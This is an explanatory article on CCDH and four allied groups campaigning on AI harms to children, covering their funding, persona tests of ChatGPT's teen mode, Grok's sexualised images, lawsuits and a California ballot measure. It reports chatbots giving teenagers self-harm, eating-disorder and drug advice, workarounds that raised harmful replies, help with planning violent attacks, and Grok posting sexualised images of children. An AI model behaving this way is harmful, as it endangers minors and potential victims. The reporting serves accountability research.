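# The Center for Countering Digital Hate among Groups Campaigning on AI Harms and Child Safety

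## CCDH and the groups it works alongside

The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until autumn 2026, is a British-American non-profit organisation. Its staff test social media and AI products, publish the problems they find and lobby governments to regulate the companies that make them. Four American organisations do related work: Common Sense Media, the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Transparency Project and the Tech Justice Law Project.

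All five are AI harms groups, meaning they campaign mainly about injuries that AI products already cause to users or the public. The existential-risk community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or destroy humanity. The two differ in which harm they put first, so the same person can belong to both, and both can support the same law for different reasons.

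### From hate speech to chatbots

CCDH began on 19 October 2018 as a London company named Brixton Endeavours Limited, and took the "Digital Hate" name in August 2019. Company records list four people at the start: Siobhan McAndrew, Kirsty McNeill, Morgan McSweeney and David Craig Roberts. CCDH calls its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, its founder. Ahmed had been a colleague of Jo Cox, the British member of Parliament whom a far-right extremist murdered in 2016, and CCDH says her death was part of the reason he set up the organisation, according to Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026).

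CCDH's political origins are disputed. McSweeney also ran Labour Together, a group inside Britain's Labour Party, and later became chief of staff to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. CCDH presents itself as non-partisan, but Paul Holden wrote in *The Fraud* that Labour Together aimed to replace the party's left-wing leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and that its resources helped to incubate CCDH. Holden's account would explain why an early target was The Canary, a left-wing news site that supported Corbyn. It explains less about why most of the outlets CCDH pursued in later years were American and right-wing, among them Breitbart News, Newsmax and The Daily Wire.

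One of the first campaigns, Stop Funding Fake News, which CCDH now hosts, asked companies to stop advertising on sites that it accused of spreading misinformation. About 40 brands and charities agreed, including eBay, Adobe and Manchester United. In 2020 CCDH also pressed social media platforms to remove individuals, such as the far-right commentator Katie Hopkins and the conspiracy theorist David Icke. Twitter took down Icke's account that November.

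From 2021 CCDH became better known for measuring how much misinformation came from a few sources. *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021) attributed 65% of anti-vaccine content to twelve people, and the Biden administration used the figure to criticise Facebook. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. Both figures could be right, because CCDH's was a share of anti-vaccine material and Meta's was a share of all views of vaccine content. Meta also complained that CCDH had not clearly explained how it surveyed the posts. This was harder to dismiss, because without that explanation nobody can tell which posts the 65% is a share of. Meta still removed or penalised material linked to all twelve. A similar dispute followed in November 2021, when CCDH attributed nearly 70% of Facebook interactions with climate-denial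 content to ten publishers and Facebook called the study misleading.

Ahmed explained the thinking behind this work in testimony to the US House of Representatives that December. CCDH (2021) described its subject as "bad actors" spreading hate and misinformation on social media. It blamed the companies' business model, arguing that people who are angry or hooked stay longer and so earn the companies more advertising money. It already listed children's mental health among the things at stake, along with democracy, the pandemic and climate change.

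CCDH's programme for legislation, known as STAR, came out of a summit it held in Washington in May 2022 with lawmakers from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. STAR stands for safety by design, transparency, accountability and responsibility. In the version that CCDH (2023) published, all four principles concern social media platforms, and the last calls for executives and owners to be prosecuted for negligence that causes harm. In a revised version, on CCDH's "About" page from shortly before the change of name, safety by design covers "social media and AI products", which companies should make safe before launch, and the line on responsibility no longer mentions prosecution. Otherwise CCDH applied its model for regulating social media to AI almost unchanged.

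CCDH began testing generative AI in 2023, when its researchers tried to draw misinformation from Google's chatbot Bard and eating-disorder advice from several chatbots and image generators. It has since relied on persona tests, in which researchers pose as a particular user, such as a 13-year-old, and record the chatbot's replies. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) brought one of these tests to a wide audience. CCDH reported that 41% of the replies recorded in a November 2026 test of ChatGPT were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The testers judged harm using their own written criteria.

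The move to AI also changed whom CCDH could blame. Its older complaint was that platforms failed to enforce their rules on users, such as people who post racist abuse on Facebook, and the argument was over how quickly the company should act. When a chatbot writes a suicide note for a child, the words come from the company's own product, so CCDH's complaint is closer to one about a defective product.

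CCDH's work has drawn opposition from X Corp., Elon Musk's successor to Twitter, and from the US government. X sued CCDH in July 2023 over its research on hate speech on the platform. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The US government has since tried to exclude Ahmed from the country, and in September 2026 a federal judge dismissed his suit to prevent his detention and deportation, as CCDH reported in *We will not be silenced* (2026).

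### A new name and a third country

CCDH appears to have changed "Hate" to "Harm" in its name in October 2026. A Newsroom America listing credits a release of 6 October to the old name, while the invitation to a webinar on 19 October, *"Homework Helper" Gone Wrong* (2026), uses the new one. CCDH announced the change in a post headed "CCDH ushers in new era of tech accountability". The heading puts the conduct of companies first, and the new word fits the newer work better, because advice to a child on self-harm or a sexualised image of a stranger would not usually count as hate.

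CCDH had opened an office in Ottawa the month before. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported in *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight* (2026) that the office consists of one employee working remotely, with support from research, communications and advocacy teams in the United States, the EU and Britain. The employee, Nicole Fournier-Sylvester, works mainly on Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act. The bill would create a new digital regulator and restrict social media accounts for people under 16 unless platforms put safeguards in place. CCDH argues that the bill does not go far enough, while OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, fears that a badly drafted version would become a blueprint for censorship and privacy violations.

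The British and American bodies are legally separate employers. The American one registered as a non-profit in 2021. They share Ahmed as chief executive and a single leadership team drawn from both staffs. Callum Hood, who works in Britain for the British body, heads research that is largely about American companies. CCDH says it aims to "increase the economic and reputational costs for the platforms" that spread harm. This aim fits both the advertising boycotts of 2019 and the chatbot tests.

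### The four other groups

**Common Sense Media** is the oldest of the five. Jim Steyer founded it in San Francisco in 2003, and parents know it for its age ratings of films, games and apps. It now rates AI products too, through its Youth AI Safety Institute, whose reviewers score each product against eight principles and then assign an overall level of risk. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT scored worst on keeping children safe and on putting people first, but was rated a moderate risk on fairness and on trustworthiness. The reviewers also credited OpenAI for protections that worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. They asked OpenAI to pause marketing the teenage version and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe product.

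The institute also surveys families. In its 2026 census, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and 40% named ChatGPT, far more than named any other. Such surveys let Common Sense Media estimate how many children are exposed to chatbots, which a persona test cannot do, but they do not show how many are harmed.

Common Sense Media sponsors legislation. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and helps a lawmaker carry it. One such bill, Assembly Bill 1064 of 2025, would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even if a state bill passes, a federal law on the same subject can preempt, or override, it. Common Sense Media also negotiates with the companies it grades, and has made an agreement with OpenAI over a California ballot measure.

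**The Center for Humane Technology** focuses on the business incentives behind harmful products. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded it in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. They argue that if a company's revenue depends on attention, its designers will keep whatever features hold attention longest, whether or not users are glad of it afterwards, and a competitor that holds back will lose users to one that does not. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) brought this argument about social media to a mass audience. In a 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin applied the same reasoning to AI companies racing to release products. On this view, removing one bad reply or feature changes little while the incentive remains. Because the argument covers a whole industry, it is harder to test than a claim about what one chatbot told one fictional teenager.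 It also extends more easily to future dangers, so the center fits the label of AI harms group less neatly than the other four.

**The Tech Transparency Project** investigates large technology companies. It started in 2016 as the Google Transparency Project, under the Washington watchdog Campaign for Accountability, and later widened its scope beyond Google. Its researchers search public records, advertisements, app stores and accounts for things that a company permits or profits from in violation of its own rules or the law. In 2024 they reported that X was giving paid-subscription perks to accounts that appeared to belong to groups under US sanctions. In January 2026 they reported that Apple's and Google's stores carried dozens of apps that could digitally undress people in photographs. Of the four groups, this one does the work most similar to CCDH's. It usually finds that something is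 on sale or online, which an outsider can check by looking, whereas a harmful-response rate depends on the testers' prompts and their judgement of each answer.

**The Tech Justice Law Project**, also called Tech Justice Law, takes companies to court. Meetali Jain founded it in 2023, and it has represented families who blame companion chatbots for the deaths or injuries of their children. Much of this litigation rests on product liability, the legal rule that can make a company pay for injuries caused by its defective product. With the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, the group also wrote a guide to remedies, the orders a court can make after finding a company at fault. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New Framework Charts Path for Effective Remedies* presents the guide as help for litigators, courts and policymakers, at a time when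 thousands of suits against social media and chatbot companies are reaching discovery and trial. Besides awarding damages to a family, a court could order a change to the product, which could protect users who never sue, provided that somebody can check whether the company has obeyed.

### The five compared, and who pays for them

A dash in the last column means only that the table lists no funder. The group may still disclose its donors.

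| Group | Founded | Main subject | Main tool | Countries | Whom it addresses | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 2018 | Harm from social media and AI | Tests and published reports | UK, US, Canada; also a team in the EU | Lawmakers, advertisers, the public | Philanthropic trusts and the public; the Ronald S. Roadburg Foundation for Canada |
| Common Sense Media | 2003 | Children and media | Ratings, surveys, sponsored bills | US | Parents, state legislators | For its Youth AI Safety Institute: philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it rates |
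| Center for Humane Technology | 2018 | Design and incentives | Public argument, films and talks | US | The public, technologists, policymakers | Charitable gifts and grants |
| Tech Transparency Project | 2016 | Conduct of large technology companies | Investigations | US | Journalists, regulators, lawmakers | Oracle was an early contributor |
| Tech Justice Law Project | 2023 | Legal responsibility for harm | Lawsuits | US | Courts, lawyers, policymakers | — |

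CCDH publishes little about its funding. Its "About" page mentions philanthropic trusts and members of the public but names none of them. In 2020 the BBC identified three British charitable funders: the Pears Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Barrow Cadbury Trust. BetaKit named the funder of the Canadian work, a private foundation set up through the estate of a Vancouver property magnate. In 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded CCDH's grant records and its correspondence with the US government, and CCDH told *The Washington Post* that it had received no American government money. None of these funders makes a chatbot, but because the "About" page lists no donors, readers cannot use it to check whether any donor has a stake in CCDH's choice of targets.

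The Youth AI Safety Institute, by contrast, states that makers of some of the products it evaluates help fund it, and that it alone controls its standards and results. Its assessment of ChatGPT does not name these companies. The harsh rating is some evidence of independence, but how much depends on whether OpenAI is a funder. A fair test would compare the institute's ratings of its funders' products with its ratings of other products.

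The software company Oracle confirmed in 2016 that it contributed to the Google Transparency Project while it was fighting Google in court over the Android operating system. This raised a different worry, that a rival's money could well affect which company the investigators look into first, though it gives no reason to doubt a document that anyone can look up.

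## How the groups gather evidence and take it to court

### Two tests of ChatGPT's teenage mode

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media published a test of these protections in October, and CCDH published one, *Safety Not Found*, in November. Both groups concluded that the protections fell short, but they designed their tests very differently.

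| | Common Sense Media | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Free and paid, registered as aged 13 to 17, some linked to a parent; a few registered as 19; all in the San Francisco Bay Area | Four, all registered as aged 13, in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, each linked to an adult's account |
| Prompts | More than 4,000, about half before the launch and half after | 120, with retries |
| Subjects | Mental health, homework, friendship and romance, age detection, parental controls | Suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, illegal drugs, parental alerts |
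| Main score | Whether replies to a teenager in crisis pointed to help | Whether replies contained harmful material |
| Result | "Unacceptable Risk" | 41% harmful, rising to 82% after workarounds |

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a crisis test for Common Sense Media. Three psychiatrists first read 390 mental-health prompts and marked 201 as serious enough to need a referral. Testers then checked whether each reply named a hotline, a particular professional or a general medical resource. The institute found at least one of these in 77% of replies before the launch and 74% after it. Its pass mark for the most severe harms is 95%, and ChatGPT fell below that on three of the five: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania.

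The institute also reported that some protections got worse with the new mode, but the evidence for this is mixed. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall and from 63% to 3% on depression, but it rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Across all subjects, the share of replies urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not have caused these changes.

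ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. Clinicians judged much of what it told teenagers in crisis to be sound. Under the institute's rules, failing to detect a crisis reliably is enough to put a product in the lowest category for child safety, so ChatGPT's "Unacceptable Risk" rating does not mean that it usually gave dangerous instructions.

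To test the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Accounts that had been through weeks of crisis testing produced only four. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of this testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and some had not. It did not say how many had, so it is unclear how much of the evidence OpenAI's objection rules out.

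OpenAI also disputed what the features were for. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) had described alerts as being for "rare cases", sent after the company's systems and trained reviewers see possible signs of serious self-harm. By that description, ordinary use should produce few alerts, but a teenager asking for a plan to end her life is surely one of the rare cases. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported a similar disagreement over Study Hours, a period in which a parent can have new chats open in a tutoring mode. Testers found it easy to leave the mode and have ChatGPT do the homework. OpenAI said it had intended this flexibility.

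OpenAI had the better answer on age detection. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote as young teenagers for seven days and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT never moved them into the teenage mode. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protection. A seven-day test cannot disprove that, although two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections.

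The institute wanted independent testers to verify the safety features before OpenAI let teenagers back onto ChatGPT. It told OpenAI to include the time of the conversation in each alert and to name a hotline in every reply where the danger called for one. It also asked for data and for pre-release access to products. ABC News noted that Common Sense Media, which issued the rating, receives money from OpenAI.

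CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable dangerous behaviour, or if it made that behaviour seem normal or attractive, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Many replies carried warnings, discouragement or details of crisis services, but CCDH still counted them as harmful if they also contained harmful information. This rule is defensible because a warning does not remove the information, but it does not account for warnings that might deter a child. The share of replies counted as harmful was highest for eating disorders, at 50%.

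The 82% figure is the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply at least once. About 49 of the 120 prompts drew a harmful reply at the first attempt. CCDH then used workarounds to retry only the prompts that ChatGPT had answered safely, and about 49 more drew a harmful reply. The workarounds therefore succeeded on about seven in ten of the retried prompts. CCDH wrote on the social network Bluesky that ChatGPT gave harmful advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses", which is easy to misread as a share of replies. If CCDH had retried each safely answered prompt just once, about half of all the replies would have been harmful.

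CCDH used the finding to ask its supporters to press Congress for stronger protections.

The two groups' percentages can't be compared directly because their tests measured different things. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to help a girl hurt herself and tells her only to talk to her mother. Common Sense Media would record a missed referral, while CCDH would record a safe reply. If ChatGPT listed dangerous drugs and added a hotline number, the reply would pass Common Sense Media's referral check but fail CCDH's test. The prompts also differed. Many of Common Sense Media's described symptoms or distress, while CCDH's published examples mostly asked for something dangerous. ChatGPT could do well on the first kind of prompt and badly on the second.

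Alerts are the only feature that both groups measured in much the same way, and their results agree. CCDH's Irish parent account received two alerts, the British account received one, and the American and Canadian accounts received none. All three concerned suicide and self-harm, and none concerned eating disorders, although OpenAI had added alerts for those in September. OpenAI's point about linking time would also apply to CCDH's test if the accounts were newly linked.

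### CCDH's tests from *Fake Friend* to *Killer Apps*

CCDH had worked out most of its method a year earlier, for *Fake Friend* (2025). Researchers invented three 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and recorded conversations of up to two hours with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. They also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, which lets software use the model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 API replies (53%) harmful.

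The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' conversations with ChatGPT and found, in the report that PBS carried, that it typically gave warnings but then provided detailed, personalised plans anyway. A Seattle radio newsroom ran its own test and confirmed some of the claims, according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*. These checks make it hard to argue that CCDH invented or cherry-picked the behaviour, but they don't verify the 53% figure, which depends on how researchers labelled all 1,200 replies.

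That figure also rests on only 60 prompts, each sent 20 times. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, which is useful because chatbots vary their replies, but a different list of 60 could have given quite a different rate. The API is a poor stand-in for a child's account because it bypasses settings in the app. This matters more now that OpenAI's protections for teenagers consist largely of such settings.

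In October 2025 CCDH compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, using 120 prompts. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme on children's online safety. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Ahmed later told the New York City Council that OpenAI had claimed its new model was safer but that CCDH had found it worse, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported.

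The comparison used the same prompts for both models, so it is better evidence of change than any pair of separate reports. But with only 120 prompts, a gap of ten points could be partly due to chance. GPT-4o's own score fell by that much, from 53% in *Fake Friend* to 43% a few months later. The drop from 53% in 2025 to 41% in *Safety Not Found* doesn't prove that ChatGPT became safer either, because CCDH had changed the prompts and moved from the API to registered accounts.

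CCDH then ran a simpler test. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin, obtained harmful replies from ChatGPT, and reported them through the form that OpenAI provides under EU law. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, but counting unanswered reports doesn't require judging what counts as harmful.

*Killer Apps*, which CCDH produced with CNN in March 2026, tested ten chatbots. Researchers used accounts set up as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and worked through 18 scenarios in which the user seemed to be planning a violent attack. They judged that about 75% of the 720 replies gave usable help. CCDH more often says that eight in ten chatbots helped, counting a chatbot as helping if it assisted in more than half of its tests. Perplexity and Meta AI assisted in nearly all of theirs.

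OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". It was probably objecting to what CCDH counted as help, which included maps of schools and political offices as well as advice on weapons. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse instructions or planning that could enable violence, but also wants to allow neutral questions about violence. A map of a school is public and usually harmless. CCDH answers that these users had already shown their intent, and that Anthropic's Claude detected it and refused. Like CCDH, Better Internet for Kids concluded from Claude's refusals that such guardrails are technically possible.

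CCDH has the stronger argument on its main point. If one chatbot could detect the danger from the same conversations, the others' help was an avoidable result of answering neutral questions. OpenAI's complaint is stronger against the 75% figure. That figure puts a map and advice on weapons in the same category, and because it pools ten products, it does not show how ChatGPT itself performed.

All of these harmful-response rates are shares of the testers' own prompts. Such tests can show that a product repeatedly gives dangerous replies, and that one model does so more than another when the prompts and criteria are the same, but they cannot show how many teenagers ask such things, act on the answers, or would have found the same information elsewhere. Even if 41% of CCDH's test replies were harmful, the share across all teenagers' chats is certainly far lower, since most of those chats are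 about other things. That lower share could still involve many children, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

Short tests may also miss dangers that build up over months of conversation. OpenAI has the records that could settle much of this. It told Fried that its larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline details to under-18s more often during the period that Common Sense Media tested. But without knowing how many conversations needed those details, nobody outside the company can tell how often ChatGPT failed to show them.

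### Grok's images and the "nudify" apps

CCDH used a different method for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into X. In the last days of 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. CCDH could therefore study what real users had made instead of inventing a user.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI tool to find photorealistic sexualised images and had people check those that appeared to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, including about 100 images of children. From this, CCDH estimated that Grok had posted roughly three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

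The larger estimate has little sampling error because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 cases in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not examine the users' requests. The three million therefore includes images that were not edits of a real person's photograph, and some whose subjects may have consented.

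For its January report on undressing apps, the Tech Transparency Project searched the app stores for terms such as "nudify". Its researchers tested the apps they found on AI-generated pictures of clothed women, so no real person was harmed. They counted 47 working apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. A market-research firm estimated that the apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times in total. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps.

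The two investigations support different demands. CCDH's estimate shows the scale of the damage over 11 days, which helps a regulator decide how urgent the problem is. The Tech Transparency Project's list gives the stores specific apps to remove, but it can't be used to measure the damage, because many people probably downloaded the apps for other purposes and nobody knows how many images they made.

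### Families and states in court

The Tech Justice Law Project starts with what happened to one person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, it and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, represented Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of conversation with companion chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat them as protected speech at that stage and let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury would decide whether the design had caused Setzer's death.

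*Raine v. OpenAI* is a similar case about ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August, represented by the law firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project. They had his chat history, and their complaint says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the conversations continued. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

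The Center for Humane Technology gave the lawyers expert advice in the Garcia and Raine cases. The center's argument about incentives becomes narrower and easier to test in a product liability case, because the family has to identify a particular feature, show that a safer design was possible and connect the feature to the injury.

Persona tests can help with only part of this. If CCDH published a failure and the company didn't fix it, a family could use the report to argue that the company knew of the danger. But ChatGPT's responses to Bridget are not evidence of what it told Adam Raine. His chat history is far stronger evidence of that than any harmful-response rate.

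CCDH's research fits state lawsuits more easily, because a state can accuse a company of misleading the public without proving what caused one child's death. Oregon sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. Oregon and Virginia also sued over Grok's sexualised images of children. According to Newsroom America, CCDH said that *Fake Friend* was helping Oregon's case and that Virginia was using its research against Musk's companies. This is CCDH's own account, and a complaint can cite a report as background without basing any legal claim on it.

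The obvious research for Virginia would be the estimate of Grok's images, although CCDH did not name it. *Fake Friend* fits Oregon less neatly. CCDH ran those tests in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September and a year before ChatGPT for Teens. They are good evidence about what OpenAI was telling parents at the time. To show that OpenAI's later promises were false, Oregon would need later tests, such as *Safety Not Found* or Common Sense Media's, and OpenAI's lawyers would certainly raise the three-hour linking period.

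## Shared letters, coalitions and the split over OpenAI's ballot measure

The five groups also join other organisations in writing to companies, regulators and lawmakers. Common Sense Media and the Tech Justice Law Project each signed two of the three recent documents in this table. CCDH and the Tech Transparency Project signed none of them.

| Campaign or document | CCDH | Common Sense Media | Center for Humane Technology | Tech Transparency Project | Tech Justice Law Project |
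|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Hate for Profit, 2020 | Member | Organiser | Not known | Not known | Not yet founded |
| Letter to Meta on companion chatbots, May 2025 | Absent | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Complaint about therapy chatbots, June 2025 | Absent | Signed | Absent | Absent | Signed |
| Letter criticising the California ballot measure, February 2026 | Absent | Absent (it co-sponsored the measure) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

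"Absent" means the group is not on the complete list of signatories. It may have agreed with the document, disagreed with it or never been invited.

Stop Hate for Profit asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020 because of hate speech. The campaign suited CCDH, which already ran its own advertising boycotts. The later documents are about chatbots and children, and CCDH had published much less on that subject by mid-2025.

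Fairplay (2025), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, published a letter to Meta signed by more than 80 organisations. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's companion chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. The signatories told Meta to stop offering such chatbots to anyone under 18 and to remove any that imitated a child. They wrote that, given Meta's record, no promises about safety, parental controls or guardrails would be enough.

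A month later, 22 organisations sent the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) to the attorney general and mental-health licensing boards of every state, and to the Federal Trade Commission. They accused Character.AI and Meta of letting "therapist" chatbots claim professional licences and promise confidentiality, contrary to the companies' own terms. As in Oregon's suit against OpenAI, a regulator could act on either accusation without proving that a chatbot had injured anyone.

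The complaint drew on the work of both groups that signed it, citing Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI and the ruling that the Tech Justice Law Project had helped win in the Garcia case. CCDH had less to contribute because it had not yet published *Fake Friend*.

### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

The California Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Governor Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. In October he vetoed AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, having sexual exchanges with the child or doing other harmful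 things.

In his veto message, reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. He had a point, because a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and a company would struggle to show that a general-purpose product could never give a dangerous one. OpenAI's lobbyists had also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

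A governor cannot veto a measure that voters pass, so a ballot initiative offered Common Sense Media a way to avoid a veto by Newsom. But OpenAI prepared its own initiative. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each initiative contained a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would win.

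On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media replaced their separate initiatives with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent. The measure would also ban advertising aimed at children and require independent safety audits. Common Sense Media gave up an important part of its original initiative, a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue under the law themselves (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026).

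Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, defended the deal as strategy, telling KQED that he would use whatever combination of methods got child-safety rules passed. He also wanted to avoid a contest between competing measures. His concern was reasonable, because OpenAI could afford a large campaign, and voters faced with two similar-sounding measures might have chosen the weaker one or rejected both. The deal also committed a leading AI company to age checks and outside audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was frank that the company gained from Common Sense Media's credibility with parents and lawmakers, because OpenAI needed public trust for what he called its "societal license" to operate.

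In the letter it signed, Common Sense Media told Meta that no guardrails would be enough. Eight months later, it was supporting guardrails with OpenAI. The two positions are compatible because the objection in the letter was based on Meta's own conduct, but by then OpenAI was facing lawsuits over suicides.

### The critics' case

On 4 February, eight organisations wrote to the heads of four legislative committees to set out their objections (Common Cause, 2026). The dispute divided recent allies, as four of the eight had signed the letter to Meta alongside Common Sense Media: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), Mothers Against Media Addiction, Protect Young Eyes and the Children's Advocacy Institute.

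They objected mainly to the definition of "severe harms", on which most of the measure depended. The definition covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A girl who became severely depressed because of a companion chatbot but did not hurt herself would not have been covered.

The critics also objected that only the state attorney general could enforce the measure. They read one clause as barring class actions, under any law, over harm that AI causes to children. A class action lets many people with similar complaints sue together, which matters most when each claim is too small to pay for a lawyer. Another clause would have stopped anyone from using California's law on unfair business practices to challenge a violation. Families would have lost important legal options, but the clauses the critics cited would not obviously have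 stopped an individual product liability suit such as the Raines'.

The critics also made a weaker objection, that OpenAI was probably exempt from the measure's privacy rules because it was a nonprofit. By then a for-profit company ran OpenAI's business, although a nonprofit still controlled it.

The rule on amendments was harder to defend. The Legislature could have changed the measure only by a two-thirds vote, and only to further its original purposes. John Bennett, who runs CITED, pointed out in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that lawmakers could not simply return in a year or two if new dangers appeared. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, had a similar worry and objected to putting the rules in the state constitution. CalMatters also described the measure as a constitutional amendment, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense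 Media announce joint California ballot initiative* described it as a change to ordinary state law. The sections cited in the critics' letter fit Ballotpedia's description, though the two-thirds rule would have made the measure difficult to change either way.

Bennett also objected that Common Sense Media's Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out the groups that had been lobbying together for strong laws. He would have expected an advocate to start with a very strong proposal and use it to bargain with the Legislature. Common Sense Media did not answer the letter's specific points, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature".

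None of the other four groups signed the February letter, although the Tech Justice Law Project had an obvious reason to care about limits on lawsuits. Several of the signatories were Californian organisations that regularly lobby on state bills, and they may not have sought many signatures from outside that group.

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

The initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot, but its backers stopped pursuing it within weeks. In a joint statement on 12 February, Fairplay (2026) and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead and promised to fight any bill that copied the initiative.

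An online encyclopedia article, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, reports that Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February, after which the backers put the initiative on hold and turned to the Legislature. They formed a coalition to support that effort and in March asked child-safety groups to endorse its policy priorities. The article also says that the campaign's first emails to such groups, sent before the coalition existed, did not disclose OpenAI's involvement. This account is second-hand, but the allegation is serious, because a group deciding whether to endorse a law on chatbots would surely want to know that a chatbot company was behind the request.

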